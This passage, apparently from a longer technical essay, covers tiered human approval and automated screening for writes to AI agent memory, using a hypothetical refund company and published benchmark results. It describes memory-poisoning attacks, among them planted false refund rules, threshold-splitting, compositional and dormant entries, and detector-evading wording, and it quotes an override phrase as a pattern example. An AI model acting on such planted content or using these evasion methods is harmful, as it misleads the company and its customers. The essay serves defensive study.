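Reviewing an entry can also take less time than checking every action based on it. If the agent handles 500 spring-sale requests, checking each one takes 500 checks, while reviewing the rule takes one. If an entry can affect only a rare kind of payment, and the payment system already has a reliable limit, checking the action is more efficient and the note can probably go through without a reviewer. Rules and permissions that many decisions rest on need their own review, as do entries used in the action check itself. For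 example, if the agent's note has become a knowledge-base article, a supervisor who looks up the spring-sale policy there will approve the refund.

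## How writes are sorted into approval tiers

A support agent may save hundreds of notes in a week, far more than the staff could read carefully, so software has to decide whether a person needs to see each proposed entry before it takes effect. The refund company's software can base this decision on five inputs: what kind of entry it is, how many people and agents will read it, how much the company trusts its source, how easily someone could undo it, and whether it involves money, access or safety.

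The kind of entry, from preference up to permission, gives a first estimate of the possible damage. That damage multiplies with the number of readers, so the same note needs more care in the knowledge base than in one customer's file. Trust in a source depends on the subject. A customer is the best authority on whether she prefers email, but she has no authority over the refund period. Money, access and safety count separately because an entry about them, such as a false note that a certain heater can stand next to curtains, can do serious harm the first time the agent uses it.

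Reversibility is harder to judge. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats it as a property of the action, which depends on how hard the action is to undo in practice and not on who approved it. Its scale puts drafts and editable fields on one level, and payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records on the next level up. Anyone can delete a saved note in a second, which fits the lower level, but the refunds that the agent has already paid because of the note belong to the higher one.

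One of Safin and Balta's examples has this ambiguity. An agent turns the criteria of public funding programmes into executable eligibility rules and writes them to a database without a person approving each one. Safin and Balta rate these writes as reversible, yet later describe the challenge as managing the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions fit, because someone can correct a rule in minutes, but an applicant it wrongly turned away may never come back. The refund company should therefore ask what damage would remain after someone restored the old version.

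The five inputs overlap with the properties that *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes for any item an agent keeps between tasks. The survey covers an item's scope (who may use it), provenance, recoverability and actionability, which ranges from evidence through preferences and policies to commitments that the agent will execute. It adds authority (what permits the item to influence an action) and mutability (whether anyone can revise it). The 435 works coded for the survey focus more on accumulating and retrieving such items than on governing them, which may be why published sorting schemes are few and the evidence for them is thin.

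### The tier belongs to the write

Assigning a tier to each write works better than letting trusted agents save what they like. One support agent may propose both the note about email and the 90-day rule within the same hour, and any single level of trust would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. An agent with a perfect record can also still read a planted page and save false information from it. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for groups of agents that share memory. Its risk score gives 44% of its weight to an entry's origin and history but only 2% to the reputation of the agent that produced it.

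The agent should not choose the tier either. When it proposes the 90-day rule, the page that suggested the rule is still in its context, and that page can also describe the rule as a minor customer preference. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives this reason in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* for keeping the decision away from any language model that has read the same untrusted content. It wants deterministic logic, meaning fixed rules that always treat the same input the same way, to make the final decision. A language model may offer an opinion, which the fixed rules re-check. A simple way to combine the two is to let a model, including the agent itself, raise a write's tier but never lower it.

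Fixed sorting rules are weak at telling a preference from a rule, because the difference depends on what the sentence means. If the agent states the kind of entry on a form, it indirectly chooses its own tier. The software can avoid most of this problem by checking for itself which store the entry is going to, whose sessions can load it, and which documents the agent read beforehand. It can also search the text for amounts of money, periods in days and words such as "refund", "approve" and "password". If the kind of entry is still unclear, the write should get the higher tier.

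*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) sorts writes by location, the most easily observed of these facts. The system helps scientists run large computations with coding agents. An agent can freely edit files in the user's workflow and data directories, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Otherwise it could change its own configuration, including the rules on what it needs permission for. The file that defines the refund company's tiers needs the same protection.

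Sorting by location works well because the software doesn't have to understand the text. It works less well inside the permitted area, where one memory file could hold both the email preference and the 90-day rule. Thareja and colleagues don't rely on location alone either. They also require the user's confirmation every time an agent submits a workflow, wherever its files are. Their evidence comes from case studies in which the controls operated as designed, and they don't report how often a prompt stopped a harmful write.

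### Integrity levels and the person who raises them

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s. Military systems already had rules to keep secrets from leaking. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba proposed rules to keep information from being corrupted. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, but military logistics depends on it in an emergency, so nearly everyone should be able to read it and almost no one should be able to change it. The same largely applies to a knowledge-base article on refunds.

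Biba gives every program and every piece of stored information an integrity level. The level of stored information depends on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. In one of his policies, the low-water mark policy, a program *s* may modify an object *o* only if the object's level is no higher than its own,

level(o) ≤ level(s),

and each time the program reads something, its own level falls to the lower of the two,

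new level(s) = min(level(s), level(o)).

Biba proves that under these rules information can never move to a higher level, however many programs pass it along. A program that reads the information ends up at or below the information's level, and can then write only at its own level or below. Summarising or re-saving a false claim therefore doesn't improve its standing, as it can when claims are laundered through ordinary agent memory.

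A support agent under this policy might start its session at staff level. Once it reads a customer's email, it drops to the customer's level and can no longer write to the knowledge base or to any memory the company relies on. This blocks the false 90-day rule, but also every useful lesson the agent could draw from talking to customers. Biba found the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lock itself out of files it needs until someone restarts it. Restarting wouldn't help an agent such as HERMES, which loads its saved notes into every new session and would immediately drop to the level of the least trusted note.

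Companies therefore need a controlled way for information to move up. David Clark and David Wilson supplied one in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that a hierarchy of levels is not sufficient for business data, where the main concern is whether the records are consistent and true. In the example from UT Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a bank's opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal its closing funds. Clark and Wilson's model lets staff change protected records only through certified transactions, which are programs that somebody has checked beforehand to make sure they leave the records valid. Data from outside must also go through such a program, which either turns it into a valid record or rejects it.

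Their other main safeguard is separation of duties, which prevents any one person from carrying out every step of a fraud. *Commercial Security* gives the example of a stockroom, where someone who both enters new stock and checks stock out could take goods and adjust both entries to match. The company therefore gives the two jobs to different people. Similarly, in a review scheme, the agent writes an entry and a reviewer approves it.

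The human approver raises an entry's integrity level. A customer's statement to the agent becomes company policy because someone with authority over the policy vouches for it. Under Biba's rule on modification, approvers can raise an entry no higher than their own level. The head of refunds can therefore approve a refund rule that a colleague in logistics can't, however carefully the colleague reads it.

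Biba's rule on reading also applies to approvers. An approver who looks only at the agent's summary and the web page it cites has seen nothing above the lowest level, and has no better basis for approval than the agent had. To raise the entry's level properly, the approver has to compare it with something more reliable, such as the written policy, or ask whoever decides the policy.

### Sorting by consequence, suspicion and stage

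AWS's guidance on building agents covers both actions and memory, and its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their consequences. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator gets a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so the agent cannot skip them. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default.

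The notification tier suits actions that an operator can stop or reverse after seeing the message. It suits memory less well, because the agent may use a new entry in dozens of chats before anyone reads the notification. AWS's guidance is also inconsistent about small writes. The three-tier scheme lets low-risk, reversible actions through, but the baseline in the advice on critical decisions requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. Under that baseline, a person would have to review every customer's email preference before the agent could save it to memory.

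AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* sorts writes to agent memory by how suspicious they look. It starts from the principle that "every write into agent memory is a trust decision" and applies it to users' messages, tool output, messages from other agents, and summaries the memory system makes by merging older entries. The checks cover an input's format, its content and whether it fits the current task. Software blocks clearly harmful inputs and sends ambiguous ones to a quarantine queue, where a person can review them alongside a record of the agent, session, time and source.

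The false 90-day rule might never enter that queue, because its wording is neither harmful nor ambiguous. A tiered scheme for memory therefore has to judge writes by their impact and reversibility, the criteria AWS applies to actions.

Risk scores combine several signals into one number. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan at the security company Forcepoint, proposes adding 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for a contact or web domain new to the organisation, 40 for a contradiction with existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payment instructions. The score also takes into account the source's reputation. If the score is high, the software rejects the entry, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user to confirm it.

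The 90-day rule would get 60 points if the software detected that it contradicts the 30-day rule and classified it as a payment instruction, but only 20 if the software classified it as an exception. A genuine change of policy would score as high as a false one, so the score can flag such an entry for human review but can't show whether it is true. Faizan has the user confirm contradictory entries, which makes sense for a personal assistant but not for the refund company, where the user is the customer who wants the refund.

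Faizan's sample code, which he offers only as a demonstration, has simpler rules. It gives 25 points each for claims of authority, words such as "provider" or "support", a web domain, urgent wording and lack of user confirmation, and it rejects any memory that scores 50 or more. The false 90-day note scores 25 and passes, while a harmless unconfirmed note that a courier's official support line opens at eight scores 75 and is rejected.

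Xiong and colleagues also use a score, but they apply it again at later stages. The MAPLE-Guard score is a weighted sum of eight signals, each between 0 and 1, with fixed weights that sum to 1. Origin has a weight of 0.24 and history 0.20. Most of the remaining weight goes to patterns in the text, such as instructions, trigger phrases and claims that somebody has already validated the entry. The guard then has four gates.

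| Gate | What it decides | Total score that stops an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Whether a new entry becomes active in memory | 0.50, if the origin or history also looks risky |
| Promotion | Whether a private entry becomes shared | 0.34 |
| Retrieval | Whether an entry enters an agent's context for the current query | 0.48 |
| Cross-agent reuse | Whether another agent may use a shared entry | None; the guard checks only that the entry is active and within that agent's scope |

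An entry that scores 0.40 can therefore stay in one agent's memory but can't become shared. Each gate except the last also blocks certain entries regardless of their total. For example, if the agent copied the refund rule in plain words from a web page, the rule's origin would score 0.85, which adds only about 0.20 (0.85 × 0.24) to the total. That is far below the threshold for writing, but the promotion gate would still stop the rule because it blocks anything the store has marked as external.

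Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on groups of eight agents, three of which the attacker controlled. They measured how many tasks the group got right and how many of the other five agents' final outputs were damaged, meaning wrong after retrieving poisoned memory. On a test of choosing actions in apps, the group got 65.0% of tasks right with only a filter at retrieval, and 21.6% of outputs were damaged. With all four gates, it got 88.4% right, and 0.1% of outputs were damaged. In a separate test with long chat histories, removing the promotion gate did the most harm of any single removal. Correct tasks fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and damaged outputs rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. An entry that was acceptable in one agent's memory should therefore be sorted again, by a stricter standard, before other agents can use it.

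The size of these gains is less reliable. In most of the tests, the guard received feedback after each task on whether the answer was correct and adjusted its trust in the entries involved. When Xiong and colleagues removed that feedback in the app test, 67.7% of tasks were correct and 16.3% of outputs were damaged with the full set of gates, not much better than with the retrieval filter. A refund company rarely finds out so quickly whether its agent was right. The guard also helped little in a stress test with 50 agents, where damaged outputs fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. One of the eight signals looks for text tied to answer options A to E, which is useful in a multiple-choice test but not in a refund department. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their weights and thresholds are the best, and a company would have to set its own.

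### Four tiers for the refund company

The refund company can combine these ideas in four tiers. It sorts writes mainly by consequence, moves suspicious ones to a higher tier, and sorts an entry again whenever it moves to a wider store.

| Tier | A write belongs here if any of these is true | What happens before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic and logged | No condition from a higher tier applies | The software records the source and keeps the old version |
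| 2. Automatic after checks | The agent will use the entry with other customers; the content comes from someone other than the company or the customer it concerns; or the entry is a summary | The software checks the format, wording and source, and moves a failed or unclear entry to tier 3 |
| 3. One reviewer | The entry is a lesson, procedure or rule; it concerns money, access or safety; its effects would be hard to undo; or it changes the knowledge base | A person with authority over the subject approves it |
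| 4. Two reviewers, including the content's owner | The entry gives the agent a permission or removes a limit; it changes a knowledge-base article about money, access or safety; or it changes the sorting rules | The person responsible for the content and a second person each approve it |

Each write is assigned to the highest tier that applies to it. In a weighted total like MAPLE-Guard's, harmless wording can offset a doubtful origin, so an attacker can lower the score by improving whichever feature is easiest to change. Using the highest tier sends more writes to human reviewers, but it prevents this offsetting and lets reviewers see which condition triggered the review.

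| Proposed write | Tier | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| A customer prefers email | 1 | It concerns one customer, who said so herself |
| A courier's tracking page runs a day late | 2 | The agent will use it with other customers |
| In an earlier chat, the agent promised a customer a $40 refund | 3 | It concerns money |
| Asking for photos of broken glass only annoys people | 3 | It is a lesson |
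| Spring-sale orders qualify for a refund for 90 days, in the agent's memory | 3 | It is a rule about money |
| The same rule as a knowledge-base article | 4 | It changes an article about money |
| Deletion of the note about the $200 limit | 4 | It removes a limit |
| Withdrawal of the temporary $300 limit after the courier strike | 1, with a reviewer's check afterwards | It only narrows a permission |

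The note about the promised refund is a chat summary, and its form alone would put it in tier 2. Its subject moves it higher, because the agent may treat a recorded promise as a reason to pay. A note stating the 90-day rule also moves up if it adds, as the false one did, that no supervisor needs to be involved. That clause removes a limit, so the whole entry goes to tier 4.

The withdrawal of the $300 limit is an exception to the highest-tier rule. While the withdrawal waits for a reviewer, the agent can keep approving refunds that should go to a supervisor. Blocking a write when nobody responds is usually the safe default, but here it would leave the old permission in place. The software can apply the withdrawal immediately if it stores the limit as a number and can confirm that the change only lowers it. An attacker could abuse this to set the limit to zero. Supervisors would then have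 to handle every refund until someone noticed, which is a nuisance but much less harmful than an unlimited permission.

### When a review pays for itself

The line between the automatic tiers and the reviewed ones is partly a question of cost. Suppose that a share *p* of the writes in some class is bad and that an accepted bad write does harm *H*, while an accepted good write is worth *V*. If the company accepts everything, the average write is worth

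(1 − p)·V − p·H.

A review costs *c*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the bad writes and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good ones, so the average write is now worth

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·V − p·(1 − d)·H − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays when

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·V.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the value of the good entries the company loses.

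In a hypothetical case, one write in 200 is bad (*p* = 0.005), and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones (*f* = 0.05). A review costs $2, and a good entry is worth $5. The left side is then 0.0025 × *H*, and the right side is 2 + 0.995 × 0.05 × 5, or about $2.25, so review pays once *H* exceeds roughly $900. If the average wrong refund is $60, a false rule has to cause 15 of them to reach that threshold. The 90-day rule could easily cause that many in one spring, but a wrong email preference will never cause that much harm.

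All of these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to *d* and *p*. The value of *d* has to come from measurements of real reviewers. If they catch only a quarter of the bad writes, the break-even harm doubles to $1,800. If instead 5% of the writes are bad, as might be true of notes the agent takes from unfamiliar websites, it falls to about $90. In effect, the company uses one of the five sorting inputs, trust in the source, to make a rough estimate of *p*, and the other four to make a rough estimate of *H*.

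The same formula applies to a second reviewer, who sees only the writes that the first one approved. With the figures above, only about 0.26% of these are bad, so the second review is worth its cost only when the harm from a bad write exceeds about $1,700. This assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both consult the same planted web page, the second might catch only a tenth of the bad writes that the first one missed, and the break-even harm rises to about $8,500. Tier 4 therefore requires review by the content's owner, who knows from her own work whether the company has a 90-day rule.

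Whether to hold a write for review can also depend on *V*, the value of a good entry. For the withdrawal of the $300 limit, *V* is the loss that the withdrawal prevents. If that is $1,000, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of such writes costs the company about $50 per write on average, and review is worthwhile only if a bad write would do more than about $20,700 of harm. The formula leaves out the cost of waiting, which strengthens the case for letting withdrawals through.

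The share of bad writes also depends on the review scheme. Attackers who know which classes the company reviews will target the others, so *p* rises in those classes. A company that sets its tiers from last year's figures will therefore tend to review too little in the automatic tiers.

### Wrong tiers and split changes

Reviewing too many writes and reviewing too few do different kinds of harm. With the figures above, sending 1,000 email preferences to a reviewer wastes about $2,240, even if each false one would have cost the company $5. It also tires the reviewers, and AWS warns that routing everything through people produces rubber-stamp approvals. Letting one rule with a potential harm of $3,000 skip review costs only about $5 on average, but that average comes from the one case in 200 in which the company may lose the $3,000. Staff will notice unnecessary reviews every day but may not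 hear about a harmful write that skipped review for months, so a company that adjusts its tiers in response to complaints will probably make them too lenient.

Some entries get too low a tier because their wording doesn't show what they affect. Suppose the agent notes that a certain courier marks parcels as delivered a day before they arrive. The note would go in tier 2 as a fact about a courier, but the refund period runs from delivery, so an agent that relies on the note will add a day to it. A list of words such as "refund" won't catch this, so the company also needs a list of the facts its rules depend on. For refunds, these include the delivery date, the order value and the condition of the goods. An entry that could change any of them counts as an entry about money.

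Other entries start in the right tier but later need a higher one. Ten notes about individual customers may be harmless, but if the agent merges them into a general lesson about how to treat customers, that lesson needs human review. The software should treat every merger, summary and promotion as a new write, even if the original notes were all approved.

An attacker can exploit the boundary between tiers by splitting one large change into small ones. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that entries designed to stay below the threshold at each step may get past MAPLE-Guard. If the courier note is in tier 2, an attacker could have it changed from one day to four, then to seven, and so on. Suppose each change adds $200 in late refunds. Each is well below the $900 at which review pays for itself, but five changes bring the note to 16 days and the harm to $1,000.

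The company can counter this by comparing each new version with the last one a person approved, rather than the previous one. The fifth change then counts as a jump from one day to 16 and goes to a reviewer. New entries need a similar running total by subject and by source over, say, a month. The total has to cover all agents together, because otherwise an attacker who can reach several of them could split the change among them. Some legitimate changes will also trigger a review, such as when a courier gets steadily worse, but reviewing the combined change once takes less work than reviewing each step.

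Running totals work only when the software can tell that the pieces belong together. An attacker could plant one note saying that spring-sale orders have their own returns page, another saying that customers have until the end of summer to use it, and a third saying that supervisors are too busy to look at seasonal orders. The notes share few words and none states a rule, but an agent that retrieves all three may well conclude that it can refund a lamp on day 80. No rule that sorts entries one at a time will reliably prevent this, although a payment system with its own 30-day limit would still block the refund.

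## What automatic content screening catches and misses

In the refund company's scheme, a note about a slow courier takes effect once software has checked it, without a person reading it first. Software also decides which other notes look doubtful enough to send to a reviewer. Both steps rely on content screening, which automatically judges a write by its text alone. In tests from 2026, screens caught most hidden commands but missed all of several hundred plainly worded falsehoods.

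### What each screen takes in and returns

| Screen | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The text and a list of phrases or formats | Match or no match |
| Classifier | The text | A probability that the text is an attack |
| Language model as judge | The text and a written question about it, sometimes with its source | A verdict or a score, often with a reason |
| Anomaly score | The text and a model of what normal text or normal entries look like | A number for how unusual the text is |
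| Contradiction check | The text and related entries or sources | Whether they conflict |

Pattern rules might match the phrase "ignore the previous instructions" or digits that pass the payment card checksum. A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. A judge is a general-purpose model whose usefulness depends heavily on the question it is given.

Some anomaly scores compare an entry's embedding with those already in the store. Others use perplexity, which for a text of *n* words is

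PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability a language model gives to each word after reading the earlier ones. Gibberish that an attacker's software has tuned to win retrieval tends to score high. The false 90-day rule is ordinary English and scores low. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tried a standard perplexity filter on a benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases. The share of corrupted answers fell only from 62.6% to 58.6%, while accuracy on tasks without any attack fell from 94.4% to 61.3%. A version they adapted to the benchmark did much better, at 30.5% and 93.2%.

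A screen can miss bad entries or stop good ones. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses similar measures for the store itself. Contamination rate is the share of stored entries that are wrong, and admission recall is the share of correct candidates that get in. Both matter because a gate that rejects almost everything can keep the store clean but leave the agent with almost no memories.

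### Good at commands and secrets

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested ten configurations, including Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's company. Aegis screens each write in four stages. The first checks length, structure and encoding. The second looks for personal data, passwords and card numbers, and the third applies pattern rules for injected commands. The fourth is a language-model classifier, which runs only if the content is untrusted or of unknown origin, is going into a shared store, or has already been flagged. Aegis rejects a write when confidence is 0.8 or higher.

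The table shows six of the configurations. Direct injections address the model openly, while indirect ones are contained in material an agent reads. The last column covers harmless sentences with words that detectors associate with attacks, such as a customer's request to ignore her previous address.

| Screen | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
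| Simple pattern rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all four stages, with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

Karunanidhi's summary pairs the recall of 83.2% with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but the 1.5% applies only to the first three stages. The full screen's rate was 3.5%, far below the DeBERTa classifier's 42.8%. Haiku on its own caught more attacks than the full Aegis screen, with the same false positive rate on these sentences. The advantage of the stages is speed, since the first three take tens of microseconds per item, compared with roughly 200 milliseconds for the trained classifiers. A company can therefore run those three stages on every write.

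Before the fourth stage, Aegis caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections. Its search for secrets caught all 155 because they happened to contain strings that looked like credentials, while its rules for injected commands caught none. A screen can therefore score well on a benchmark for reasons that won't apply to later attacks.

### False statements with nothing to detect

Karunanidhi then tested the Aegis screen on ordinary false statements. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, in which the agent had to find each answer among roughly 250 stored exchanges. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it in wording close to the question's. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. None of the planted exchanges contained commands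 or trigger phrases, and Karunanidhi did not try to tune them against the retrieval system.

The 360 planted exchanges made up 1.2% of the corpus. The screen rejected none of them, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted exchange ranked first for every question. The agent retrieved 15 entries each time, and 20% of them were planted, so all three false exchanges typically reached the model. Some of the remaining accuracy came from the model declining to answer when it was unsure.

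This was a weak attack, and an attacker who adjusted the wording after each attempt would probably do more damage. The accuracy figures come from one product, one embedding model and one answering model, so another system might lose less accuracy. The zero is more likely to hold for other systems, because there is a reason to expect it.

Suppose two companies receive the same note, "Spring-sale orders qualify for a refund for 90 days," but it is true at only one of them. A screen that reads only the note has to treat it the same way at both companies, so it will be wrong at one. Karunanidhi makes the same point about the playlists, arguing that a screen would need the right number to reject the wrong one, and that the memory would then be unnecessary.

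An automatic judge knows enough about the world to reject a note saying that parcels arrive before the courier collects them, but it doesn't know a company's refund period. Wording can also reveal a liar, as when a website asks an assistant to remember it as a trusted source. Screening text can therefore catch careless liars, but it can't be relied on to catch one who writes as an honest person would.

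### Whether contradiction checks close the gap

The argument does not apply to a contradiction check, which compares a new entry with others in the store. In the LongMemEval test, the exchange with the correct number of playlists was in the same store as the planted ones, but Aegis did not compare them. A check that did might have flagged many of the 360, so the zero result applies to screening by text alone, not to every automatic check made when an entry is written.

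Gao and colleagues provide evidence that comparison helps. Their consistency check, run when a record is written, cut the success rate of attacks using a single false record from 45.4% to 4.8%. However, these records were fairly blatant, such as a claim that a company's software is now hosted at an attacker's web address.

The check works only if it finds something in the store that conflicts with the false entry, and it may misclassify the 90-day note as an exception to the 30-day rule. Even when it finds a conflict, it can't determine which entry is correct. Always keeping the older entry would block genuine policy changes, and always keeping the newer one would let an attacker overwrite anything.

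Another weakness of comparing a note with its cited source is that the source itself may be false. *ConsistencyGate* counts a stored fact as correct if it matches the context the agent took it from, so a false rule copied accurately from a planted web page counts as correct. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in teams of six agents with a common store. They adapted the consistency check from A-MemGuard, a published defence. The check compares a claim with its cited sources and the nearest stored beliefs. It admitted between 82% and 100% of the false claims, depending on the model.

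Judges did little better in that study. A judge using Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, admitted 47.3% of the false claims and 43.5% of the true ones, showing no sign that it could tell them apart. Once admitted, a false belief that nothing else in the store contradicted appeared in 97% to 99% of the answers that depended on it.

### Full trust for 54 malicious entries

Some systems turn the judge's assessment into a trust score and keep using it after the memory is written. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built such a system for an agent that answers questions about health records. The attacker tried to make the agent treat one patient's identifier as another's, so that a doctor would see the wrong record.

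A guard model gave each candidate entry a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer was correct. Further checks looked for known poisoning phrases. The software stored only entries with a high enough score. At retrieval, the score declined with the entry's age, and it left out anything below a threshold.

With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the system rejected all 23 candidates, none of which scored above 0.4. This kept the memory free of poison by leaving it empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each of the 82 a score of exactly 1.0. Of those, 54 were malicious, and all 54 contained the marker "Knowledge:", which was on the list of phrases the moderation stage was supposed to look for.

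With a threshold of 0.5, the filter at retrieval would have removed none of the 82, because it reused the score that was already wrong. A second check catches the first one's mistakes only if it uses different information. Both models are old, so the counts may not carry over to current ones, but a stronger guard would have the same flaw if the system used its score twice.

### Screening for consequences

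*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports more success with a screen that considers what an entry could do. The paper's attack, GhostWriter, sends an office assistant an email or calendar invitation containing a polite request or a false fact, such as that a colleague has a new email address. Across five memory systems and four models, undefended agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and the attack later changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

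Prompt injection detectors were easy to evade. One trained detector, DataFilter, found none of the planted messages. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of the politely worded ones.

Torres and colleagues then tested three policies for what the agent may save. The first, S1, has a model decide whether the information will be useful. S2 has the model score four properties between 0 and 1 and combines them in fixed formulas,

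usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust,
vulnerability = type × (1 − origin).

The agent saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a workflow has 0.7 and a fact has 0. An email from a client has an origin score of 0.5, and an untrusted email has 0.2.

If the false refund rule counts as a fact, its vulnerability score is 0 whoever sent it. If it counts as a workflow from an untrusted email, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which still passes. Even a direct instruction from a client scores only 0.5. As these scores suggest, S2 let most of the planted messages through, with Gemini 2.5 Flash admitting 70% to 84% of them.

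S3 checks each entry against a list of seven items. One is vulnerability, where the lowest score means the entry could change the agent's behaviour, and any entry scoring below 0.6 fails at once. The other six cover sensitive data, the source, contradictions, instructions, whether anyone could verify the claim, and whether the agent needs it. A second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first model. With three of the four models tested, S3 admitted an average of 15% of the planted messages. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that couldn't handle the checklist, it admitted 77%.

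Torres and colleagues also built a retrieval screen, which drops entries that are irrelevant to the current request, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With S3 and this screen together, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on Llama. With some models, agents' answers on a simulated working week got worse by 0.01 to 0.04 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. None of the attackers knew about the defence or adapted to it.

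S3 probably does better because polite wording doesn't hide what an entry would change. It also uses information about the sender, so it is more than a content screen. Like Faizan's risk score, it can't distinguish a genuine new refund rule from a false one, so it would be more useful to the refund company for sending entries to a reviewer than for rejecting them.

### Split and dormant attacks

An attacker can also make the harm appear only after the write. Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on ten models. A direct attack uses one harmful record. A compositional attack spreads the content over several plausible records, like the three notes about the spring sale that together imply a longer refund period. A dormant attack has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as a note to blind-copy the month-end report to an outside address. The table shows the share of cases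 in which the agent gave the answer the attacker intended.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
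| Combination of retrieval ranking, write validation and anomaly filtering | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that defences that screen entries as they are written weaken when attacks are compositional or dormant. The attack success rates that remained under these defences support this, but they differ partly because the attacks had different success rates without any defence. Relative to no defence, the consistency check prevented 89% of direct attacks, 56% of compositional ones and 64% of dormant ones. The judge prevented about three quarters of both direct and dormant attacks, and 57% of compositional ones. A dormant entry often contains its full harmful instruction, which a judge can read. Compositional attacks are harder to detect because no single write contains the harm. Once an agent had retrieved all the pieces, they corrupted its answer in 83.6% of cases.

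In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark published in October, a keyword filter and a memory sanitiser gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash limited protection, and a judge reduced attack success only modestly.

### What screening costs when nobody attacks

Most writes at the refund company are harmless, so even a small false positive rate can affect many of them. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, another benchmark for long-term memory. The test used 750 conversational turns and 255 questions, and ran each defence three times.

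A filter with eight patterns for injected commands never fired. A provenance check never fired either, because the conversations carried no information about origin. A model that labelled each turn as suspicious or benign blocked the same three turns in every run, for a total of 9 out of 2,250, or 0.4%. It increased the agent's use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 1.5%.

The fourth defence judged each retrieved memory separately before it reached the agent. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, including at least one for 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, only 2 contained anything that justified dropping them, while 26 were relevant to the question. Three of those 26 removals turned a right answer into a wrong one. This defence increased token use by 3.0%, and all four together increased it by 4.5%.

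Overall accuracy did not change detectably. The retrieval filter had an estimated gain of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so a loss of a point or two is still possible. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points, but Bhowmik traced 2.9 of those points to the defended and undefended agents mistakenly being run on different models.

At a rate of 0.4%, a company that saves 1,000 notes a week would get four false alarms a week, which reviewers could easily handle. However, that rate comes from friendly personal conversations, and a refund department's notes contain far more instructions, complaints and mentions of money. A company should measure the rate on its own notes before it lets a screen reject anything.

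### Writing or retrieval

Researchers disagree about where the main defence belongs. Dash and colleagues argue for placing it where entries are written to the store, starting with narrow rules on what the agent may save. Poisoned entries look like valid facts or policies, so defences against prompt injection at the agent's input miss them. Karunanidhi argues that screening entries as they are written can't detect a plain falsehood, so the main defence must be at retrieval.

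Karunanidhi's own retrieval results show how difficult that is. Aegis ranks an entry by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question, a trust value for the channel it came through, and some smaller terms. The trust value is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. With weights *w*ₛ for similarity and *w*ₜ for trust, the trusted entry stays ahead as long as the untrusted one's lead in similarity is below

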